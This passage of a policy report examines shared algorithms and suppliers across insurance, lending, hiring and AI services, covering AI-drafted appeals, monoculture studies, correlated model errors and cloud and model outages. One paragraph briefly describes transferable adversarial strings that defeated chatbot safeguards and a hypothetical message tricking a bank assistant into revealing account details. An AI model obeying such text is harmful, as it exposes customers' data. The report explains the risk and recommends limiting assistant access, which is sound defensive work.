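Many patients have no protection under these state laws. Most American workers with insurance through their job are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. State laws also tend to cover only judgements of medical need, so they may not apply when an insurer refuses a treatment because the plan excludes it. Medicare Advantage follows federal rules, which forbid insurers to judge medical need by an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances and require a health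 professional to review refusals based on medical need. Those rules were already in force in June 2024, when insurers made the refusals that they later reversed 95 per cent of the time.

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a national standard and issued an executive order against them in December 2025. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws, though the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing more.

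Nearly all these laws regulate how an insurer refuses without reducing what it gains by refusing. A regulator could offset that gain by fining the insurer for each reversed refusal, but the fine would have to be large. Ruth's insurer gains $7,371 per refusal on average, and only about 17 in 100 refusals are reversed, so cancelling the gain would take a fine of about $43,000 per reversal. It would be cheaper to increase the number of appeals, which a regulator could do by automatically sending every refusal of nursing care to an independent reviewer.

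The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor, so that it can see who refuses unusually often. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

### Appeals written by AI

Patients can now appeal with very little effort. They upload the refusal letter, medical notes and insurance policy to a service, and a language model drafts an appeal that cites the coverage rules and clinical guidelines. Some of these services charge a fee and others are free, such as Fight Health Insurance, which the software engineer Holden Karau built. Doctors and hospitals use similar tools, and a general chatbot can do much the same.

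Companies that sell tools for appealing refusals advertise how many appeals they win. But insurers in the inspector general's data reversed 95 per cent of the refusals that people appealed with ordinary letters, so a high success rate does not show that a tool is good. The tools could do more good by getting people to appeal who otherwise wouldn't.

If half of the 9,840 untested refusals in the example of 100,000 requests were wrong, the original appeals corrected 29 per cent of all wrongful refusals. If AI tools then doubled the number of appeals to 4,320, with the new ones drawn at random from the untested group, half of the extra 2,160 would succeed, making 3,132 reversals in all. Appeals would then correct 45 per cent of the wrongful refusals. However, the overturn rate would fall from 95 per cent to about 73 per cent, and a manager might present this as proof that the insurer's first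 decisions had improved. Assessors should therefore consider the overturn rate and the appeal rate together.

The tools have drawbacks for patients too. A model may add a symptom that isn't in the notes, and an insurer that spots the error has a reason to doubt the rest of the appeal. The US health privacy law covers insurers and health care providers but not most technology companies, so a patient who uploads her records to one of those companies may lose that protection. The tools also help least when a patient is too ill or confused to use one and has nobody to do it for her. Ruth would need help from her daughter, or from a hospital employee with half an hour to spare.

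### When both sides automate

Insurers will change their practices too. In a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, cited by KFF, 84 per cent used AI or machine learning for some purpose, including prior authorization. Hospitals use AI to write up visits, prepare requests and choose the billing codes that pay most. KFF asks how these opposing uses affect the overall cost of health care, and nobody has a good answer yet.

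More appeals would likely mean more work for the people who read them. At half an hour each, the 2,160 appeals take an insurer 1,080 hours. If every refused patient appealed, they would take 6,000 hours. The insurer could hire more reviewers, refuse less, or have software read the appeals. Patients would want it to refuse less, and the formula suggests that this would sometimes be the cheapest option, because a refusal that someone is sure to appeal and win is worth nothing to the insurer. Software would also be cheap, but if the model that refused Ruth also judges her appeal from the same notes, it will probably repeat its mistake.

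Insurers could also respond by demanding things that a language model can't produce, such as a signed form, a phone call from the surgeon at a set time, or another examination. That would bring back the burden the tools had removed, and it would fall on patients who had no such help as well as on those who had sent the insurer large numbers of letters.

Automation on both sides might instead prevent many disputes. Federal rules will soon require some insurers to exchange records electronically with doctors and patients. A hospital's software could then compare Ruth's notes with the insurer's criteria before sending the request, detect that the physiotherapist's assessment is missing, and prompt someone to supply it. CMS hopes WISeR will move towards automatic approval wherever possible. If many refusals come from incomplete files, such checks could help patients more than any appeal. The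 remaining disputes would be about medical judgement, and for those Ruth would need a clinician who has time to examine her case and gets no share of the savings.

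## Whether the same people are refused everywhere

Ruth has only one insurer, but someone turned down by a bank or landlord can usually apply to another. This often helps more than an appeal, because the new provider can answer in days and has no earlier decision to defend. It helps little if the new provider uses the same algorithm or the same data. Irena's three applications in effect got a single decision, because all three organisations checked the same register.

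### Counting the people whom everyone refuses

Suppose three lenders each refuse 30 per cent of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the decisions are independent, meaning that one lender's refusal tells us nothing about what the others will do, the share of people whom all three refuse is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent

When lenders that each refuse 30 per cent of applicants run the same algorithm on the same data, they all refuse the same 30 per cent. If they decided independently, fewer applicants would be refused by every lender. Each lender's own records look the same in both cases, so no lender can detect the problem alone. Researchers measure systemic rejection by comparing the share of applicants whom every lender refused with the share expected if decisions were independent.

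A gap between the two figures doesn't prove there is a problem, because good lenders should often agree. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 applicants could not repay. Each of three lenders refuses 180 of them and, by mistake, 120 of the 800 who would repay, which makes 300 refusals. Even if the lenders share nothing and make their mistakes independently, all three will refuse about 146 of the people who can't repay and 3 of those who can. That is 15 per cent of applicants, more than five times the 2.7 per cent prediction.

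When three lenders share an algorithm, they all refuse the same 300 people, including 120 who would have repaid. If the lenders decided independently, all three would refuse only about 3 of the people who would have repaid. The harm is this increase, and measuring it requires knowing who was creditworthy. The shared algorithm also protects some people, because only 20 of the 200 who can't repay get a loan. With independent lenders, about 54 of them would get a loan from at least one lender and might then lose their savings or their home.

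### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when decision-makers share an algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the staff it replaces. This can happen in ordinary times, whereas earlier critics of monoculture worried mainly that a shared algorithm would fail everyone at once in a crisis.

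In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or buy one from a vendor that sells the same ranking to every firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose two lenders can each finance one of three small businesses, one of which is outstanding. A lender's own staff rank the outstanding business first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The vendor's algorithm ranks it first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent.

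| Chance that the outstanding business gets a loan | Both lenders use their own staff | Both use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the lender that chooses first | 60% | 70% |
| From the other lender | 28% | 15% |
| From either | 88% | 85% |

If the first lender to choose overlooks the outstanding business, the other lender's staff assess it afresh and pick it over the remaining business 70 per cent of the time. If the lenders share an algorithm, the second lender uses the same ranking as the first, so the outstanding business gets a loan only if the algorithm ranked it first or second.

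When both lenders use the algorithm, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of financing the outstanding business. A lender that went back to its own staff while its rival kept the algorithm would have only a 40.5 per cent chance. So both keep the algorithm, although both would do better if neither used it.

Sharing an algorithm usually has a small effect on the quality of the people hired. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, average quality is 0.551 when the firms share an algorithm and 0.552 when they don't. In another, total quality is about 4 per cent lower with sharing. They also found ranking models in which sharing makes no difference, and a case in which it helps. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a hiring example in which 73 per cent of the people hired are highly productive if two AI screeners look at different information,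 and 69 per cent if they look at the same information.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos, proves that if firms choose freely between shared and private rankings, the total quality of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable. Roughly, if the firms did any worse, good candidates would be going unhired, and some firm would gain by switching to another ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they allow for their rivals' use of the same algorithm instead of simply following its ranking.

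The guarantee of one half assumes that each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. The guarantee weakens as rankings break this condition, as would happen if the algorithm consistently undervalued people with foreign qualifications, and without the condition the loss may have no limit. The models also measure what firms gain, and a small loss to firms could still be a large loss for the few people whom every firm overlooks.

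### What happened to three million job applicants

The best measurement of systemic rejection comes from hiring, not from banks, insurers or public services. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

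Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on games played by at least 50 of the client's current employees. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count this as rejection because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at applicants without a recommendation.

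Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 per cent of applicants, about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, the models rejected 4 per cent, or about 21 people, from all ten. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.6 to 6 per cent. For every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than the study's own baseline, which allows for differences between positions.

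The study found 42 models used by more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that used the same one. Most of the excess came from different models that relied on the same games. An applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days, so a single poor performance could count against them for that long.

The people who applied to ten positions may not be typical, since those who get a job early stop applying. So pymetrics ran its models on a random sample of applicants, and 939 of them got results from 495 models. The least successful person still passed 52. But nobody applies for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues limited each person to positions that attracted similar applicants. Applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions for fewer than 0.1 per cent of them to be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing the screening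 only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

For comparison, the study reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that did not all use one vendor. The share of applicants who heard from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics, although the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted employers' replies instead of test results.

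Pooling the data also hid racial differences. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, which meets the usual American guideline that the lower rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. But in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants fell short of the guideline by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people.

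The main limitation is that Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. Some of the models may have agreed because they were right, like lenders who agree about people who can't repay.

There seems to be no published equivalent for lending. Banks see only their own refusals, and a credit bureau sees which lenders checked someone's file and which then opened accounts, but not why the others didn't. Shared screening does exist in other services. American banks often check people who want a current account with ChexSystems, a company that keeps records of problems such as unpaid overdrafts for up to five years. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for many American landlords, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. It denied the allegations.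 The case shows how one company's score can affect someone's applications to many landlords, but not how many people it shut out.

### Does monoculture exclude more people, or different ones?

The philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 result, think critics have exaggerated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they point out that monoculture changes who is left out but not how many. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whichever algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm leaves out the ten it ranks lowest. With different algorithms, someone can miss out even if every firm ranks her second, because each firm may give its job to somebody else.

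They concede that the argument fails if each firm accepts everybody above a fixed pass mark, because different algorithms will then accept more people in total. They reply that, for jobs, this would mean assuming that using different algorithms creates more jobs. That reply is convincing for jobs, but they also apply the argument to lending, saying that creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

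Most consumer lenders don't have a fixed amount to lend. A lender with a pass mark of 620 normally lends to everyone above it and raises more money if many people qualify. If 1,000 people apply to three lenders that each refuse 30 per cent, 300 people get no loan when the lenders share an algorithm, compared with 27 when they decide independently. The totals would be the same only if money were short. If the lenders had enough for just 700 loans, independent lenders would have to raise their pass marks until each refused about 67 per cent, because 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is 0.30, and 300 people would miss out either way.

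Hedden and Raghavan could still be partly right about loans, because lenders that decide independently approve more people who can't repay. In the example with 200 such applicants, about 6.4 per cent of borrowers would default with independent lenders, compared with 2.9 per cent with a shared algorithm. Lenders would respond by charging more or raising their pass marks, so some of the extra approvals would disappear.

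| Service | Is the number of places fixed? | Likely effect of a shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Current accounts | No | More people without an account |
| Consumer loans | Only when money is short | More people without a loan, partly offset by fewer defaults |
| Benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies | No | More people wrongly refused if several offices share a record |
| Rented homes | Roughly, in the short term | Different people miss out |
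| Housing vouchers and other capped schemes | Yes | Different people miss out |

Even when the number of people who miss out is fixed, it can matter a great deal who they are, because the same people may miss out every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm responds to changes in a person's circumstances, and that different algorithms can also keep leaving out the same person. But some records that count against people change slowly or are wrong. For example, a tenant whose file wrongly shows an eviction can't improve her ranking by paying her rent.

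They also give two arguments for a shared algorithm. Discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. And when providers use different algorithms, the people who gain most are those who are able to make many applications. Irena needed three evenings to log in to one service, so she would not be among them.

### Pooling what different lenders know

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared algorithm wastes information. If several lenders judge an applicant separately, each may notice something that the others miss. In their simulations of hiring, firms that judged 1,000 candidates independently chose better people than firms with one shared estimate of the same accuracy.

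A shared algorithm may also learn less over time. If it refuses everyone who has never had a credit card, nobody finds out whether these people would repay. When lenders use different algorithms, one of them may accept a few of these people and learn that they are good customers. Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for a simple model in which people choose repeatedly between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. Over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to settle on the worse option than people in separate groups. The advantage of separate groups shrinks if some people experiment or have different tastes.

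Their remedy is a single algorithm that keeps the variety by combining the separate judgements, for example by averaging them. This algorithm chose the best candidates in the hiring simulations, narrowly ahead of the independent firms. The example of 1,000 borrowers shows the possible effect on lending if three lenders with independent errors agreed to follow a majority vote.

| Arrangement | Creditworthy people whom everyone refuses, out of 800 | People who can't repay but get a loan, out of 200 |
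|---|---|---|
| Three independent lenders | 3 | 54 |
| One shared algorithm | 120 | 20 |
| Majority vote of the three | 49 | 6 |

Combining algorithms by vote leads to far fewer mistakes than using a single algorithm, but it still shuts out 46 more creditworthy people than independent lenders do. That drawback didn't matter in the hiring simulations, where the number of jobs was fixed. A combined algorithm is therefore a better remedy for housing vouchers, which are also limited in number, than for bank accounts.

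It would also be hard to build. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that someone would have to collect all the information the separate lenders use, which might cost more than it is worth. The lenders would have to share customer data with rivals, which privacy and competition law may restrict.

### Different language models make the same mistakes

The vote works only if the lenders make different mistakes. Many services now use language models to read documents and answer questions, and models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes.

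*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If a question has three wrong answers, models that picked among them at random would agree about a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

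*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on public test results and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one test, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors. As models improve, they will probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may be common to all of them.

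*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some errors that both made with high confidence. All four models it compared were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. The sample was small and the excess over chance was not statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the other two studies.

These results matter for any provider that uses one model to check another. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 people, and a second model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time checks those cases. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will catch about 90 of the wrongful refusals. If it repeats 60 of the first model's mistakes, it will catch only 40, and the other 60 will seem more likely to be correct because two models agreed on them.

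Before buying a model, a provider can test whether it tends to make the same mistakes as another model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer, and compares that share with what chance would produce. The provider would need a few hundred old cases with known answers, like those an assessor plants to test human reviewers.

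Telling models to differ may not help much. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises an experiment in which language models and people played games that rewarded them for choosing differently from other players. The people did so, but the models stayed about as similar as before.

### Shopping agents and the first offer

An AI shopping agent can create a monoculture among customers, because thousands of them may send the same agent to the same shops. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop and asked agents to buy one of eight products for a typical person, randomly varying the products' positions, prices and ratings.

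The agents' choices were concentrated, and no agent ever bought certain brands of stapler. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25 per cent of the time. When Google updated its model, the market shares changed substantially although the products had not. A small seller could therefore lose much of its trade overnight because of a model update, without doing anything wrong.

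All three models also favoured products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row had about the same effect as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When one product was only slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. Newer models made this mistake less often than older ones, so today's agents may do better than these 2025 models.

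*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents in a simulated market where businesses sent them offers. The agents usually took the first acceptable offer, and in many cases chose the second and third only 0 to 7 per cent of the time. This favours the business that answers fastest. Suppose Irena's agent asked three lenders for a loan of 5,000 euros, to be repaid in full after a year, and they offered 8, 10 and 12 per cent. Taking the first offer to arrive would cost her about 100 euros more on average than taking the cheapest. She could prevent this by telling the agent to wait for all three offers, if it allows that.

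*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews this early evidence and concludes that demand from AI agents may be more uniform than demand from people, though there is little research on what this means for markets. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, agents choosing carriers began in extreme agreement, but whether this lasted depended on how the market worked. When a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, agents have a reason to go elsewhere, but a lender or online shop that can always take one more customer has no such limit.

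So far, researchers have mostly tested agents on ordinary purchases, where a bad choice, such as the wrong stapler, does little harm. Agents that choose people's insurance or energy contracts could do much more harm.

### Remedies

Each provider could decide some borderline cases at random. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours a remedy of this kind for screening job applicants. Suppose three lenders share an algorithm with a pass mark of 620, and each separately approves a random quarter of the people who score just under it. Someone who applies to all three then has a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one loan, instead of none. On the scale used for Marta, about 20 people repay for every one who defaults at a score of 600, so the lenders would lose some money, but they would also learn whether the algorithm is right about these people. One objection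 is that two people with identical files could get different answers. Random selection is also a poor way to decide who gets a benefit, because people who meet the conditions are entitled to it.

Another approach is to train several models that fail on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this is possible with a single dataset. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. If a person's refusal depends on that randomness, retraining the model several times can give each provider a version that makes different mistakes, but retraining on the same data won't help if the refusal comes from the data itself.

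Suppose one past borrower in a thousand is a seasonal worker, and these workers repay reliably although their income stops every winter. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may refuse them. With 5,000 records the chance falls below 1 per cent. Real lenders have many more records, but mostly of people they approved. If a lender has always refused seasonal workers, a bigger sample of its records will not include them either.

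A second opinion works best if it uses different evidence. A lender that checks an applicant's bank statements may approve someone whose credit file is wrong, while another model using the same file probably won't. Irena needed a second opinion from someone willing to look at her son's foreign lease.

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in borderline cases | Loans and job screening | Treats identical people differently |
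| Retrained models | Errors that come from randomness in training | Cannot supply missing data |
| Combined algorithm | Services with a fixed number of places | One refusal still counts everywhere |
| Second opinion from different evidence | Errors in a shared record | Costs more and takes longer |
| Correcting the shared record | Errors that the person can prove | Depends on the person finding the error |

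The last remedy makes monoculture useful to the customer. When Irena's son was finally taken off the register, the correction reached the allowance office, the housing association and the bank together. If each had kept its own records, she would have had to prove the same fact three times. But a shared record needs a faster correction process than a separate one, because each day of delay keeps the person from several services instead of one.

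### How an assessor can check

An assessor should first ask the provider which companies supply its model, scores and data, and whether its main competitors use the same ones. Different brand names are weak evidence of separate systems, since two banks may buy fraud checks from the same firm.

The best test starts with people who applied to several providers, ideally identified from a credit bureau's records and with their consent. Suppose 500 people applied to the same three lenders, each of which refuses 30 per cent. If the lenders' decisions were independent, all three would refuse 13 or 14 of the same people. If all three actually refused 75, experienced staff should decide those 75 cases again, using documents that the lenders did not see. If the staff find that 15 of the 75 were creditworthy, then all three lenders wrongly refused about 3 per cent of the applicants, and the true figure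 is probably between 2 and 5 per cent.

Most assessors will have access to only one provider, but they can phone 200 of the people it refused three months earlier and ask whether they applied elsewhere, what happened, and what evidence each provider asked for. If nearly everyone who succeeded applied to the only lender that reads bank statements, an error or gap in the shared credit file is a likely cause of the other refusals.

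## Whether many services can fail at once

A correlated failure, like the login outage that kept Irena from uploading her certificate, can leave everyone without service, including people every provider would have accepted. Providers can easily overlook this risk because each records only its own downtime.

### What a shared supplier costs the customer

Suppose two banks are each out of service 0.1 per cent of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. A customer with an account at both can still pay for her shopping unless both fail together. If their failures are independent, the share of the time she has neither is:

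0.001 × 0.001 = one millionth, or about 32 seconds a year

If every failure comes from a supplier the two banks share, both go down together for the full 8.8 hours. Each bank is down for as long as it would be if they failed independently, but a customer with accounts at both can no longer use one when the other fails.

Real banks share some suppliers and not others. In the table, each bank's downtime stays at 8.8 hours, and only the part that comes from a shared supplier varies.

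| Share of each bank's downtime caused by the shared supplier | Time both are down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| All | 8.8 hours |

A bank could truthfully tell an assessor that its cloud company causes only a tenth of its outages. But if a second bank uses the same company, those shared outages make the time when both banks are down about a hundred times longer than if their outages were unrelated.

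### A supplier stops

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other organisations. In October 2025 a fault at its data centres in Northern Virginia lasted about 14.5 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) traces it to two copies of a program that updated the network addresses of a database. The slower copy overwrote the newest list of addresses with an old one. The faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. Engineers repaired it by hand in under three hours, but by then the systems that start new servers had fallen so far behind that recovery took the rest of the day.

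An Amazon Web Services outage locked customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain out of their online banking and took down the tax authority's website, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. National Rail and a London Stock Exchange data feed failed too. The Paypers' *AWS outage disrupts global apps and services* lists the American payment services Venmo and Chime and the messaging app Signal among the other services affected.

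Some people could not phone for help either, because many companies run their call centres on Amazon Connect, an AWS product. Callers got busy tones, error messages or silence. AWS's own customers couldn't open a support request for almost three hours. The support system had switched to a backup in another region as planned, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate users.

The following week Microsoft's cloud failed, and PublicTechnology reported that NatWest and Heathrow Airport were among the British organisations affected. Opening a NatWest account in response to the first outage would therefore have given a customer little protection against the second.

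### An update breaks everything that receives it

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that run its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Many of these machines were in hospitals, airlines, banks and emergency call centres, which buy such software because they need to keep running. In England, GP surgeries lost the system they use for appointments and patient records. Staff often had to repair machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

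No AI model was at fault there, but AI services also receive shared updates, which can make a model worse without stopping it. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of work, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. An office that used the model to read payslips would have got some worse readings without any outage. Providers that use the same model would get worse readings at the same time, so they wouldn't find the problem by comparing results with each other, but they would find it by running the same few hundred old cases every day.

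### One attack works everywhere

In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that passes claims between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. They got in through a remote login that had no second security check. The company disconnected its systems to contain the attack, and for weeks some pharmacies couldn't check what a patient's insurance would pay. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 per cent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care.

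Attackers may be able to reuse the same text against many providers' AI systems without breaking into a supplier. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of characters designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models also worked on several companies' commercial chatbots, though hardly ever on Claude. If a message tricks one bank's assistant into revealing account details, an attacker will try it on every bank that uses the same model. A bank can limit the damage by giving the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's account.

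AI may also make ordinary attacks more common. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance officials in August 2026 that AI could make attacks on financial firms faster, cheaper and easier to repeat at scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

### Systems react alike

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). People can cause such shortages without AI, as in March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. If a million savers let agents move their money, and the agents read the same rumour in the same minute, a sound bank could run short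 of cash before its managers had read the rumour. There is no record yet of AI agents causing a bank run.

Software that switches automatically to a backup can have a similar effect, even when each customer's decision to use it is sensible. Suppose three AI suppliers each handle 100,000 requests a minute and have room for 130,000. One stops, and its customers' software splits their requests equally between the other two. Each now gets 150,000 requests a minute and fails 20,000 of them. If the software immediately resends the failed requests, the load rises further and both suppliers may collapse. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, recommends limits on how often and how fast software may retry.

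### A supplier withdraws the model

Engineers usually repair an outage within a day, but a withdrawn model may never come back. In June 2025 Windsurf, whose programming tool was built partly on Claude, said Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Two months later, OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. After complaints, it restored one of them within days for paying users.

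Suppliers normally give businesses weeks or months of notice before they retire a model, which may be too little for an allowance office that spent a year testing the old model on its own cases. A supplier might also suspend a model without notice, for instance after finding a dangerous fault. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, describes the Financial Policy Committee's concern that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once.

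### Outages of AI models in 2025 and 2026

Late on 9 June 2025, Pacific time, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers disconnected many of them from the network. At the peak, about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25 per cent of the requests that other companies' software sent to OpenAI's models. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because the engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers.

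Companies that had built customer service on OpenAI's models were affected very differently when OpenAI's systems failed. Zendesk (2025), a customer service software company, recorded errors in its OpenAI-based tools over about 33 hours. Its engineers did nothing to fix them because the fault was OpenAI's. The 33 hours probably overstate the disruption, since they include the 18 hours between the recovery of OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's confirmation that the problem was resolved. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025) reports 18 minutes of slowness and errors in its customer service agent before the company switched to another supplier's model. Customers of a shop that used either product could not have known about this difference.

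Similar but smaller failures have continued. IsDown's *Reported Third Party Event* (2026) reports that an OpenAI fault affected the customer service company Kustomer for about three hours in February 2026. Zendesk's *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026) describes another that lasted 42 minutes.

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed on the same morning. Claude's outage lasted almost three hours and Grok's up to three and a half. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's first fault in about half an hour, but errors returned. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once.

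Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports company explanations that suggest at least two separate causes. OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic cited only an infrastructure issue. The Memphis outage may well explain the failures of both Claude and Grok, since they failed within minutes of each other and WIRED mentioned a computing partnership involving Anthropic and SpaceXAI, but neither company has confirmed this.

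ChatGPT and Claude could have failed together by coincidence. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. At those rates, the chance of an OpenAI incident beginning during a three-hour Claude outage would be between 7 and 14 per cent. Most logged incidents are smaller than this one, so a coincidence of this size was less likely. But as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out, separate failures at the same time cause much the same trouble as a shared one.

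Notebookcheck also collected the suppliers' published figures for the 90 days to early September. The connection that other companies' software uses was available 99.94 per cent of the time at OpenAI and 99.5 per cent at Anthropic, which means about 1.3 and 10.8 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, a service provider able to switch between them would have been without both for only about 23 seconds. Outsiders can't check whether the failures were independent, because the companies don't publish everything they depend on.

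### Which of these were failures of AI

None of the outages resulted from a model's bad judgement. The table separates the cases in which AI services stopped from those that only show how a shared component can fail.

| Event | Duration | Cause | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Days, for many machines | Faulty update | None |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 15 hours | Operating system update | AI services stopped |
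| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 3 hours | Blank fields in a policy update | None; some AI services stopped |
| AWS, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | Defect in address software | None; ChatGPT was among the services disrupted |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Almost 6 hours | Oversized file sent to the whole network | The file fed a model that detects bots |
| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, September 2026 | Up to 3.5 hours | At least two separate faults, probably | AI services stopped |

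The failure at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, comes closest to a failure of AI, but the fault was in the file, not in the model's decisions. Tauschek's account of the June 2025 failure at Google Cloud shows why counting suppliers isn't enough. Cloudflare's login and data storage services also broke, because one of them kept its data with a supplier that failed along with Google. An organisation that had bought from both Google and Cloudflare would still have had a single point of failure for those services.

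A service that adopts AI adds another supplier to the computing, login and phone systems it already needed, and that supplier usually runs on the same few cloud providers. If the AI also replaces the staff who used to take over when the computers failed, the same kind of outage does more damage than before.

### How few suppliers there are, and who watches them

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's. Many firms use more than one, since the figures add up to more than 100, but the survey doesn't show whether they could switch between them in an emergency. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80 per cent of the firms. In an earlier British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial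 services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of those reported, and the top three model providers for 44 per cent.

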